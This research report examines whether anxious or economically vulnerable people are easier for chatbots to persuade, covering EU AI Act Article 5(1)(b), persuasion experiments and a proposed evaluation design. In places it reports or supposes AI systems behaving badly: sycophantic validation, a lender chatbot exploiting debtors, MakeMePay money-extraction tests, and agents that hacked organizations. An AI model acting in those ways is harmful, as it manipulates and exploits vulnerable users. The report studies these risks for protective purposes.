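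Transcripts alone can't show that the chatbot's agreement changed anything, because someone who suspects a conspiracy may become more convinced even without a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that talking to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict made people less willing to repair the relationship. This suggests that validation affects people, but it doesn't show that it affects distressed people more.

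### Do distressed people use chatbots more?

Some anxious people use chatbots a lot. In two of the clusters that Sharma and colleagues describe, people asked the same question repeatedly, often about their health and sometimes for more than 100 exchanges, even when the answers were consistent. Despite this heavy exposure, the chatbot's reassurance did not persuade them for long, so they would be poor evidence that anxious people believe whatever a chatbot tells them.

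Such conversations are a small part of overall use. A study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025, cited in Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). On Claude, about 0.3% of all conversations fell into the clusters for moderate or severe emotional attachment. But neither figure measures how much distressed people use chatbots. A frightened person asking how to stop an eviction would probably be counted as seeking practical guidance, which made up 28.8% of ChatGPT use.

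Signs of vulnerability became considerably more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the Claude conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether more vulnerable people were using Claude, users were revealing more about themselves, or different people were leaving ratings.

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who had used it as a companion were lonelier.

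Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Money might explain both. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that young people's wellbeing was more strongly linked to household finances, safety at home and supportive relationships than to their online habits. A teenager whose parents can't afford for her to go out with friends might be lonely and talk to a chatbot for the same reason.

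Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether using AI assistants affects loneliness. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, a random half for two weeks and the rest for one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended.

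This experiment is good evidence that using AI can make people a little lonelier, though loneliness could also lead people to use AI more. It doesn't explain Gallup's result about companionship, because 84% of Zhao and colleagues' participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity. All the participants were also willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state, so the experiment provides no evidence that AI use causes anxiety.

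The experiment suggests another way AI could make people easier to mislead. Some participants who gave up AI asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. If people who start using AI ask those around them less often, they may hear fewer second opinions that could correct a chatbot's bad advice.

Distressed people may also be more drawn to chatbots that talk like friends. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two conversations about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot spoke like a caring friend. In the other, it was supportive but made clear that AI has no feelings. The adolescents trusted the friendly chatbot more and felt closer to it. Those who preferred it were more anxious and stressed, and had worse relationships with family and peers, than those who preferred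 the other chatbot or liked both.

Reading two short conversations can't have caused the adolescents' anxiety or damaged their friendships. That makes it more plausible that distress attracts people to friendly chatbots, but 90% of the adolescents had already used ChatGPT, which could have affected both their preferences and their relationships. They only read the conversations, so the study doesn't show how often they would use such a chatbot or whether they would follow its advice.

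Distress and poverty may even reduce some people's exposure to AI. Spark and Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study of young people in which those who did not use AI were the most socially isolated, had the lowest socioeconomic status, and reported elevated loneliness, anxiety and sadness. The largest group used AI often but within limits, and had the strongest social lives. A much smaller group gave AI human roles and used it in the riskiest ways.

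This complicates the worry that people in hardship are more exposed to AI persuasion, at least among the young. A few distressed people may use chatbots very heavily while many others barely use them. If people in hardship were a fifth of the population, equally susceptible and half as exposed as everyone else, but each change of mind harmed them three times as much, they would suffer about 27% of the total harm. In the earlier example, where they had twice the exposure, they suffered 60%.

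## The EU ban on exploiting economic vulnerability, and the safeguards tested so far

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's economic situation, even though nobody has shown that people in economic difficulty are easier for AI to persuade. The ban would probably stop a chatbot from pushing expensive loans on people who can't pay their debts, but it gives little protection to people who are merely anxious or afraid of losing their jobs.

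There is little evidence on other safeguards. In one experiment, labelling messages as AI-written made no detectable difference to how persuasive they were. In another, a lesson on how language models work reduced persuasion, but the result was only just statistically significant. Neither experiment appears to have measured the effect on distressed people separately.

### What the ban requires

The ban applies only if four conditions hold, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*:

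- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation".
- The exploitation materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the ban means, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

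Materially distorting behaviour means influencing it substantially, so that people do something they would not otherwise have done. The ban applies even if nobody intends this, so a company could break the law with a chatbot that learned during training to exploit people.

Article 5(1)(a) separately bans manipulating or deceiving anyone, vulnerable or not, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) has no such requirement because, according to the European Commission, vulnerability already reduces that ability.

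This difference matters for people who are short of money. In the payday study, they reasoned as well as other people but wanted cash sooner. A lender accused of manipulation could argue that its customers understood the loan, but that defence would be weaker against a charge of exploiting their economic situation.

Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and who suffers it. The Commission says that harm that would be minor for most people may be significant for a vulnerable group.

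The Commission also says that people in the protected groups are generally less able to recognize or resist exploitation. The experiments on hardship don't establish this for people with money problems, so the ban is easier to defend on the grounds that exploitation harms them more.

### Who counts as economically vulnerable

The European Commission interprets the word "specific" as referring to a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, not to one person's unique circumstances. People in extreme poverty are the clearest example. The ban mainly concerns lasting situations, but it may also cover temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness. It does not cover loneliness or grievances, because anyone can experience them.

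The Commission does not discuss fear of job loss or ordinary anxiety, so the last three rows of this table are interpretations:

| Situation | Does Article 5(1)(b) cover it? |
|---|---|
| Extreme poverty | Yes |
| Over-indebtedness or temporary unemployment | It may |
| Fear of losing a job | Probably not, because the person still has the job |
| Temporary anxiety | Probably not, because anyone can feel it |
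| A lasting anxiety disorder | Possibly, as a disability |

Disability includes long-term mental impairments that, together with other barriers, keep people from participating fully in society. A severe anxiety disorder could qualify, but a high score on a trait anxiety questionnaire would not be enough.

The ban therefore covers economic hardship much better than economic threat. For example, a well-paid translator who expects software to take over their work would probably get no protection until they had lost that work.

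### A chatbot that sells expensive loans to people in debt

Suppose a lender's chatbot works out from a conversation that a customer can't keep up with repayments, then recommends a €500 loan that will cost €200 in interest and fees. The European Commission gives a similar example of a banned practice, in which an algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble.

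Whether a chatbot breaks the ban depends partly on how it chooses its customers. Selling to people in debt is not enough to count as exploitation, because many of them, such as many people with mortgages, are not over-indebted. Choosing customers by postcode could count if the postcodes closely track poverty. Choosing them by phone model would not, because the model is too weak a sign that someone belongs to a vulnerable group.

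Distortion may be the hardest condition to prove, because some customers would have taken the loan anyway. An experiment could help estimate the sales chatbot's effect. If 30% of similar customers took the loan after talking to the sales chatbot and 10% after talking to a neutral one, the sales chatbot would have changed the decisions of about 20 people in every 100. But under the law, aiming to distort decisions is enough, so a regulator might only need to find instructions to target desperate people.

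Losing €200 could lead to eviction for someone already behind on the rent. All four conditions therefore seem to hold, and the ban would probably apply.

The chatbot could be legal under this clause if it recommended the same loan to everyone and never tried to find out who is in debt. People in debt might still suffer most of the harm, because they ask about loans more often and can least afford the fees. The Commission says that a system that inadvertently has a worse effect on disadvantaged people does not automatically exploit them. It can count as exploitation if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, but does nothing about it.

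The ban therefore covers AI systems that exploit economic vulnerability, but not those that merely pose more risk to economically vulnerable people. EU consumer law might still help people in debt, because it also bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, even when they don't cause significant harm.

### A chatbot that persuades anxious people

If someone waiting for a biopsy result asks a chatbot about health insurance and it persuades them to buy an expensive policy, Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't apply. The ban on manipulation and deception may still apply, depending mostly on how the chatbot persuaded them.

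If a chatbot is open about selling insurance and gives accurate reasons to buy it, this is lawful persuasion, even if the customer would have refused when calmer. It would be manipulation if the chatbot secretly detected the customer's anxiety and chose that moment to offer a higher-priced policy. The European Commission gives almost the same example, involving hidden emotion recognition in advertising, and another in which a system uses background sounds or images to make people anxious.

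Even then, the AI Act would ban the manipulation only if it impaired the customer's ability to make an informed decision and was likely to cause significant harm. Frightening someone into buying a €20 bottle of vitamins would probably not violate the Act.

The bans leave a bigger gap for wrong advice. The Commission says a chatbot that incidentally gives false information may not be using deceptive techniques, particularly if its provider has warned users and taken precautions. If anxiety makes people worse at rejecting bad advice, as Gino and colleagues reported, unintended errors could hurt anxious people most without breaking either ban.

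### No announced cases so far

The bans have applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted that EU countries still had no practical experience for judging the bans. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

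Who oversees a chatbot depends partly on who built it. The European Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most others (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

A lender that built its chatbot on another company's model would therefore usually answer to a national authority. Its customers couldn't use the online form described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is only for systems that the AI Office supervises. National authorities were slow to get ready. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that only eight of the 27 EU countries had a contact point on the Commission's list in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

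No authority appears to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(b). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, to providers of general-purpose models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely in early December, but they would concern AI agents that hacked other organizations (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

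The European Commission is watching some uses of AI that matter more to distressed people, including AI companions, mental health chatbots and AI for collecting debts, where it is particularly concerned about vulnerable consumers. It thinks the most harmful mental health chatbots may already be illegal under the two bans.

### What developers test for

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is its policy for severe risks from its most advanced models. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that the company has added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm. The company tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for this capability.

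King mentions no requirement to report results separately for people who are poor, anxious or otherwise vulnerable. DeepMind didn't ask participants about their finances or mood, so its studies couldn't have produced such results. The company is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in situations where people might be more susceptible, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

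In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one AI model tries to get money out of another. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of up to 57% for GPT-4o. In the paper's own experiment, a chatbot tried to get money out of people, and 32.4% of those without special training agreed to pay. Tests between models may therefore overstate how easily people give in. They also can't show whether people in financial difficulty give in more often, because models have no finances of their own.

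The EU now requires providers of the most advanced AI models to address large-scale risks, and the European Commission lists harmful manipulation among them. The Commission's announcement does not mention separate results for vulnerable groups.

### Labels did not make AI messages less persuasive

Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are AI. This should help against chatbots that pretend to be human, but it may not make people harder to persuade.

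*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. About a third of the participants, chosen at random, saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw a label saying a human expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label.

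The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, although 92% of participants said they believed them. The labels also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The result was similar for people with different levels of education, political knowledge and experience with AI. Older people reacted more negatively to messages labeled as AI than to those labeled as human. Hedrih mentions no comparison by anxiety, income or job security.

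The AI label described the model as an expert trained in US policy, which might have reassured some people and put off others. A plain "written by AI" label could have a different effect. Anxious people might trust a chatbot more if its label makes it sound expert, since in the outbreak experiments they put more trust in organizations that could help.

A label saying that a chatbot is AI also leaves out what the chatbot is for. Someone in debt would probably learn more from a notice that a lender pays the chatbot's operator a commission. But in Gino and colleagues' disputed experiments, anxious people relied on an adviser just as much when they knew the adviser had a conflict of interest, so even that notice might not protect them.

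### Playing at training a model

Fan and colleagues tried teaching people how AI works through LLMimic, an online exercise in which participants pretend to be a language model in training. They predict the next word in a sentence, then copy the style of good answers, and finally choose between two answers to earn a higher score. Some of the material shows how models persuade, for example by appealing to emotions or making a message personal.

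The researchers randomly gave 141 Americans this exercise, which takes about 15 minutes, and showed another 133 a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot in one of three situations:

- It asked for a donation to Save the Children.
- It tried to get money for no particular reason, as in OpenAI's MakeMePay test.
- It helped them choose a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "featured".

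Across all three, the exercise reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99, p = 0.045). If half of people would otherwise be persuaded, about 37% would be after the exercise. The confidence interval is wide and includes almost no benefit.

Persuasion fell in each situation, but Fan and colleagues present these reductions as descriptive, not statistically significant. Each group had only about 45 people per situation, too few to detect anything but a large effect, so we can't tell whether the exercise works against a chatbot trying to get someone's money.

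It also isn't clear that the exercise improves discernment. After it, fewer people gave to the charity, and fewer gave to the chatbot that had no good reason for asking. Those who did pay gave more to the charity than payers in the video group ($72 compared with $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 compared with $61). This is encouraging, but only about 15 people in the video group agreed to pay the other chatbot, so a few large payments could explain the difference in the amounts it received.

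The exercise raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but these ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. The exercise might have worked by making people temporarily more alert. The researchers tested people right after it, so the benefit may not last.

The main analysis adjusted for education and experience with AI, but not for anxiety or hardship. Participants also knew the payments were imaginary, so the experiment doesn't show how people in hardship would protect real money.

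Making chatbots' replies shorter and slower removed their advantage over coached debaters. This might protect people without requiring them to learn anything, but the researchers did not report whether it helped distressed people in particular.

### Should a chatbot try to detect distress?

A chatbot that recognizes that a user is in serious debt could explain the full cost of a loan, suggest free debt advice or refuse to sell. The EU bans AI systems from exploiting economic vulnerability, but the European Commission allows banks' AI systems to consider customers' economic situation to protect and support vulnerable people, provided they follow other laws.

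But the same information is just as useful for selling. A company could build a tool to steer people in debt away from expensive loans, then use it under new management to find customers for those loans. Users might not notice the change. Even a company that behaves well has to keep a record of who seems desperate, which a hacker could steal or a buyer of the company could exploit.

Detecting distress could also be patronizing. There is little evidence that people in hardship are worse at judging arguments, so it would be wrong to treat them as unable to decide for themselves. If a chatbot refused to discuss loans with them, they might go to a worse lender. It might also withhold helpful persuasion, such as encouragement to claim a benefit.

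False alarms would be common when the problem is rare. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. If software flagged 95% of these conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about 6% of the flagged conversations would involve a severely vulnerable user. With the same error rates, 83% of flags would be correct for a problem that affects a fifth of users.

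EU rules on emotion recognition offer some protection against secret profiling. Companies must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, and its use is already illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it counts as high-risk, but the European Commission says the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. The emotion recognition rules apply to biometric data, such as faces and voices, so they may not cover a chatbot that infers distress from what someone types.

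For most financial decisions, it would be better to protect everyone. Before recommending any loan, a chatbot could state its total cost and mention free debt advice. This would take customers who don't need it a few seconds, and it would also help people who hide their debts. Anyone could request stronger measures, such as a day's wait before borrowing, although the people who need them most might not.

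The case for detecting distress is much stronger in an emergency. If a chatbot wrongly classifies someone as suicidal, the person sees a helpline number they didn't need, but someone could die if it misses a real crisis.

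## An evaluation that could detect a concentration of risk

Regulators and developers are choosing safeguards without knowing whether distressed people are easier for AI to persuade, encounter more AI persuasion, or lose more when it works. One way to find out would be to combine a randomized trial of susceptibility, a test of whether models answer distressed users differently, and monitoring of real conversations. Nobody appears to have combined all three, so this section proposes how to do it, using methods taken mostly from published studies.

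### How the trial would work

Researchers would first survey a large group of adults, asking whether they had struggled to pay bills in the past year and how likely they thought they were to lose their job in the next one. The survey would also include the 20 trait anxiety questions from the State–Trait Anxiety Inventory. Researchers would then invite equal numbers of people in and out of hardship to take part, with equal numbers of more and less anxious people in each group.

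If 15% of adults are in hardship, finding 2,800 of them would mean surveying about 18,700 people. The survey should take place at least a week before the trial, because questions about debt could remind everyone of their money worries.

Each participant would then go through these steps:

1. Rate how likely several claims are to be true, from 0 to 100.
2. Do one of three short tasks, chosen at random: write about something that worries them, read accurate information about how automation could affect their own occupation, or describe a typical evening.
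3. Answer the six-item short form on state anxiety, so that researchers can check whether the task worked.
4. Talk to a persuasive AI, a human persuader or a chatbot with a neutral topic, again chosen at random.
5. Rate the claims again and make a small decision with money that the researchers provide.
6. Learn which claims were true, and complete another survey a month later.

People without jobs would do only the first or last of the tasks in step 2.

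Only the tasks and conversations are assigned at random, so a difference between people who are in hardship and people who aren't could have another cause, such as age or health.

The neutral chat would measure any change in beliefs that the tasks themselves cause. Comparing the AI with the human persuaders would show whether anxious people are easier to persuade in general or only when the persuader is an AI.

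Everyone rates the claims before the tasks, so researchers can adjust for starting beliefs without hiding any effect of anxiety. They should not adjust for how confident people feel after the tasks, because anxiety may make people easier to persuade by lowering their confidence.

The tasks would need a pilot. *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019) tested eight-minute combinations of video, music and written statements on 445 people online, but the aim was to induce sadness and happiness, not anxiety. Leon and colleagues found that writing tasks can also fail.

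The tasks may also affect people differently. Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015), in *The impact of stress on financial decision-making*, had 47 volunteers play a card game for money under the threat of unpredictable electric shocks. Stress made people with low trait anxiety choose the losing decks less often, and its effect varied with people's symptoms of anxiety and depression. The study was small, but it suggests that a trial of only calm people could miss the effect on anxious people, or even find the opposite.

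### Telling discernment from a readiness to believe

In half of the persuasive conversations, the AI would argue for something true, and in the other half for something false. This approach worked in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), where AI persuaders steered people towards either right or wrong answers. The deceptive persuaders reduced accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points compared with a control group.

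People who accept more false claims don't necessarily have worse judgement, because they may be readier to believe everything, including the truth. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, separated these possibilities with two formulas from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

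H is the share of true claims that people accept, and FA (for "false alarms") is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a d′ of 0 means people can't tell true claims from false ones. A lower c means people more readily believe claims of either kind.

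Here are some invented results:

| Group | Accept true claims | Accept false claims | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm people | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Anxious people, if they are readier to believe | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Anxious people, if they discern less well | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

In both anxious rows, people accept 60% of false claims. In the first, they also accept more true claims than calm people do, so an accurate chatbot would help them more. In the second, they gain nothing extra from an accurate chatbot and lose more to an inaccurate one.

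Puebla and colleagues used these measures to test whether distraction makes people gullible. They had 634 people in Chile, nearly all students, judge Covid headlines, sometimes while remembering a five-digit number. The extra task slowed people down and impaired their recall of the number, but it didn't make them accept more false headlines. This is another reason to test whether money worries weaken judgement rather than assume they do.

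The trial should withhold the right answers until the end, because people who ask a chatbot about a loan rarely find out straight away whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people who learned the right answer after each conversation followed a reliable chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

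Without feedback, even calm people may show so little discernment that anxiety can't reduce it further. A random subset of the conversations should therefore include a clue that the adviser may be unreliable, such as a notice that it earns a commission.

### Consent and the limits of harm

Researchers would frighten participants, many of whom would already be in difficulty, and tell some of them things that aren't true. The consent form should warn them about both. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the consent form disclosed that the study involved some deception, and participants afterwards received the correct answer to every question. Akbulut and colleagues went further, ending with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure people had understood what was real.

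*Emotional activation in video conferences equals that in in person meetings* cites evidence that established methods of inducing emotions lower people's mood only temporarily. This is less reassuring for people expecting eviction than for volunteers in general. *Mood effects on semantic processes* warns that upsetting material can seriously destabilize people with mood disorders or a recent bereavement, and recommends telling participants what to expect and screening them beforehand.

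Screening out people with severe symptoms removes some of the people this trial is meant to study. A reasonable compromise would be to include them but always give them the neutral task. Researchers could still measure how much a chatbot persuades them, but would analyse their results separately from those of participants whose task was assigned at random.

*Virtual Reality Mood Induction and Body Image Disturbance in Adolescents* describes safeguards that a persuasion trial could adopt. The researchers cancelled or postponed a session if a teenager's depression score exceeded 28, which indicates severe depression, and they ended mood-lowering sessions with material designed to raise mood. A persuasion trial could also stop early if participants were still more anxious at the end of their sessions than at the start.

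Participants shouldn't risk their own money. They could decide what to do with a bonus of a few pounds, then receive all of it whatever they chose. The false claims also shouldn't be able to hurt anyone before the debriefing. A chatbot could misstate how quickly interest builds up, but should never tell someone in debt to ignore a letter from a court.

Researchers have to correct false beliefs at the debriefing, so a follow-up a month later can't measure how long those beliefs would have lasted. It could still measure how long persuasion by accurate claims lasted and whether the corrections worked. If anxious people were more likely to still believe a false claim, the debriefing would not be protecting them well enough, which researchers should know before running a similar study.

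### How many people the trial needs

Suppose for now that the trial compares only the persuasive AI with the neutral chat, with half the participants in each. The total number of people it needs is

N = 4s²(2.8)² / (d²p(1 − p))

where:

- *N* is the number of participants in both conversations together.
- *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome, roughly how far people's final ratings typically lie from their group's average.
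- *d* is the smallest difference between the AI's effects on distressed people and on others that researchers want to be able to detect.
- *p* is the share of participants who are distressed.

The formula comes from the variances of the group averages. The *pN* distressed participants are split evenly between the two conversations, so the average rating in each of those groups has a variance of 2*s*²/*pN*. The AI's effect on distressed people is the difference between the two averages, so its variance is twice that, or 4*s*²/*pN*. For everyone else, the variance of the effect is 4*s*²/((1 − *p*)*N*). The variance of the difference between the two effects is the sum of their variances, which simplifies to 4*s*²/(*Np*(1 − *p*)). Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

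The 2.8 is the number of standard errors by which the true difference must exceed zero. A result is significant at the 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall below that threshold half the time. Adding 0.84 raises the probability of a significant result, known as the study's power, to 80%. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *N* gives the formula.

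Cherlin, Bigirumurame and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula for medical trials in *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials*, although the variances in one intermediate line of their derivation are half what they should be.

With *s* = 20, the trial would need about this many people:

| Difference to detect | Half of participants distressed | 15% distressed |
|---|---|---|
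| 5 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 5,600 | 10,900 |
| 1 point | 50,000 | 98,000 |

Recruiting equal numbers of people in and out of hardship therefore roughly halves the size of the trial. Reducing *s* also makes the trial much smaller. If adjusting for starting beliefs lowered *s* from 20 to 15, the 5,600 would fall to about 3,100.

The full trial would have to be larger. To test whether anxiety changes discernment by 3 points, about 5,600 people would have to talk to the persuasive AI, half hearing accurate arguments and half inaccurate ones. With an AI group of that size, the neutral-chat and human-persuader groups would each need about 1,900 people. The total would be about 9,300 people if the trial used only the anxiety and neutral tasks, or 14,000 if it also used the economic-threat task. These are large numbers, but Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people for their trial.

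The follow-up would be much less able to detect a difference. In the 2025 political trials, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If a 3-point difference between anxious and calm people shrank in proportion, to 1.2 points, detecting it would take about 35,000 people. Some participants would also drop out. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants in their opinion experiments, 2,782 of roughly 4,000 responded. If people in hardship were less likely to return, those who did might be unusually well off, so researchers would have to report how much the result could change under different assumptions about those who didn't return.

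### Why a null result in a small subgroup means little

With *s* = 20, a trial needs only about 75 people to detect an average effect of 12.9 points, the amount the chatbots moved opinions in the 2026 British experiments. A trial large enough to show that AI persuades people can therefore be far too small to show whom it persuades most.

Suppose 1,000 people take part and 15% of them are distressed. The standard error of the difference between the groups would then be about 3.5 points. If the estimated difference is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +7. Distressed people might therefore be 7 points easier to persuade even if the researchers accurately report that they found no difference.

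A true difference of 3 points would be significant in only about 13% of such trials. To reach significance, an estimate would have to be at least 6.9 points, more than twice the true difference. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, works through a similar case in which a study has 80% power to detect an average effect, and the effect differs between two equally sized groups by half that amount. The study has only 10% power to detect this difference, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes 16 times as many people, because it is half the size of the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, and each of these quadruples the sample needed.

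Researchers can also go wrong by testing each group separately instead of directly comparing the AI's effects on the two groups. Suppose the AI moves everyone in the trial of 1,000 people by 5 points. The result for the 850 people who aren't distressed would be highly significant, while the result for the 150 who are would probably not be. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that distressed people resisted the AI. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons differences between groups seem to appear in so many small studies.

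A null result is informative only if the interval around it is narrow. In a trial with 10,900 people, an estimate of zero would have an interval of about 2 points either way, which would rule out a difference large enough to matter much for most purposes.

### Testing many moderators

Testing more characteristics makes false alarms more likely. If none of 14 independent characteristics affects susceptibility, testing each at the 5% level still gives a 51% chance that at least one will look significant. Further splitting the sample by age, region and phone model could make some group look vulnerable in almost any dataset.

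Researchers should therefore name the trial's main tests in advance, such as tests of induced anxiety and measured hardship. Testing those two at a 2.5% significance level each, instead of 5%, would require about a fifth more people. Researchers could explore other characteristics with a correction for multiple tests, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their 14, and then check anything interesting in a new sample. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) argues that when data suggest a subgroup, the analysis has to account for how researchers found it.

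The same paper describes Gail and Simon's (1985) distinction between effects that differ in size and effects that differ in direction. If a debt chatbot leaves calm people much better informed and anxious people slightly better informed, recommending it to both still makes sense. If it leaves anxious people worse informed, recommending it to everyone would harm them.

### Do models answer distressed people differently?

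The trial fixes what the chatbot argues, but real chatbots can also change their answers when someone sounds upset. To test this, researchers can send a model pairs of prompts that contain the same facts, with an expression of distress added to one prompt in each pair.

Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, did this with 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that doctors may either treat or monitor. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude four versions of each case: a clinical summary, a neutral account by the patient, the same account with a stated fear of treatment, and the same account with a stated fear of going without it. They ran every prompt five times on each model and compared the most common recommendation with the hospital specialists' decision.

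Most recommendations stayed the same. The clearest change was in Claude, which switched from recommending treatment to giving a noncommittal answer in ten cases when the patient feared treatment, and never switched the other way (p = 0.002). Across the three models, adding anxiety moved 10 recommendations towards the specialists' decision and 18 away from it. That imbalance, which Narayan and colleagues emphasize, is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way.

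The neutral patient's account is the right baseline for judging the effect of anxiety. When cases were told in the neutral patient's voice instead of as a clinical summary, Gemini withdrew a recommendation to treat in seven cases and added none. Anyone who compared the anxious patients' accounts with the clinical summaries would have wrongly attributed some of this change to anxiety.

A change in advice may also be appropriate. Someone who says they dread brain surgery has revealed a preference that a good doctor might take into account. A cleaner test would add a sentence expressing distress that has no bearing on the right answer, and add a sentence of the same length to the neutral prompt. Running the neutral prompts twice would also show how many recommendations change by chance.

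To test whether anxiety changes a model's advice about debt, researchers could describe the same balance, interest rate and income in every prompt, then add either "I'm terrified and can't sleep" or a remark about the weather. They could check whether the model still states the full cost of a loan, mentions free advice and corrects the user's mistakes. Hardship is harder to test, because a person about to lose their job should get different advice. Debt advisers would have to write down the right answer for each situation so that researchers could compare error rates.

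*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) suggests such tests can find real differences. Training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.43 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 8.87 points when the user expressed sadness, anger or happiness.

The evaluation should score sycophancy separately from failures to offer support that the user deserves, as *FIGS* (2026) does. When the researchers told models to stick to the facts, sycophancy fell, but failures of support rose and were often severe. A developer who measured only sycophancy might make a chatbot colder to a frightened person and count that as progress. In the same tests, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so single questions like those about aneurysms will miss most of them.

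### What simulated users cannot show

To test longer conversations, researchers often use another language model to play the user, which is cheap and puts no one at risk. These simulations can show how a chatbot responds to a user who keeps sounding frightened, but not whether a frightened person would believe the chatbot.

Simulated users also differ from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

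Neither study tested persuasion or distress, but the second suggests that a simulator that works for the average user may not work for a particular group.

### Monitoring real conversations

To measure exposure, developers would have to study how people actually use their chatbots, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude.

Evaluators should report how often vulnerable users and others receive misleading or manipulative replies, both overall and within the same topic. The overall comparison shows which group faces more risk, and the within-topic comparison shows whether the chatbot treats vulnerable users differently. Both comparisons should account for conversation length.

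Different raters should judge the user and the chatbot. In the Claude study, a single model judged both. One rater could see only the user's messages and rate vulnerability. Another could check the chatbot's factual claims, and whether it disclosed costs, without seeing the user's signs of distress. Hiding the user's messages removes context, so people would need to check a sample of full conversations, especially those that either rater marked as serious.

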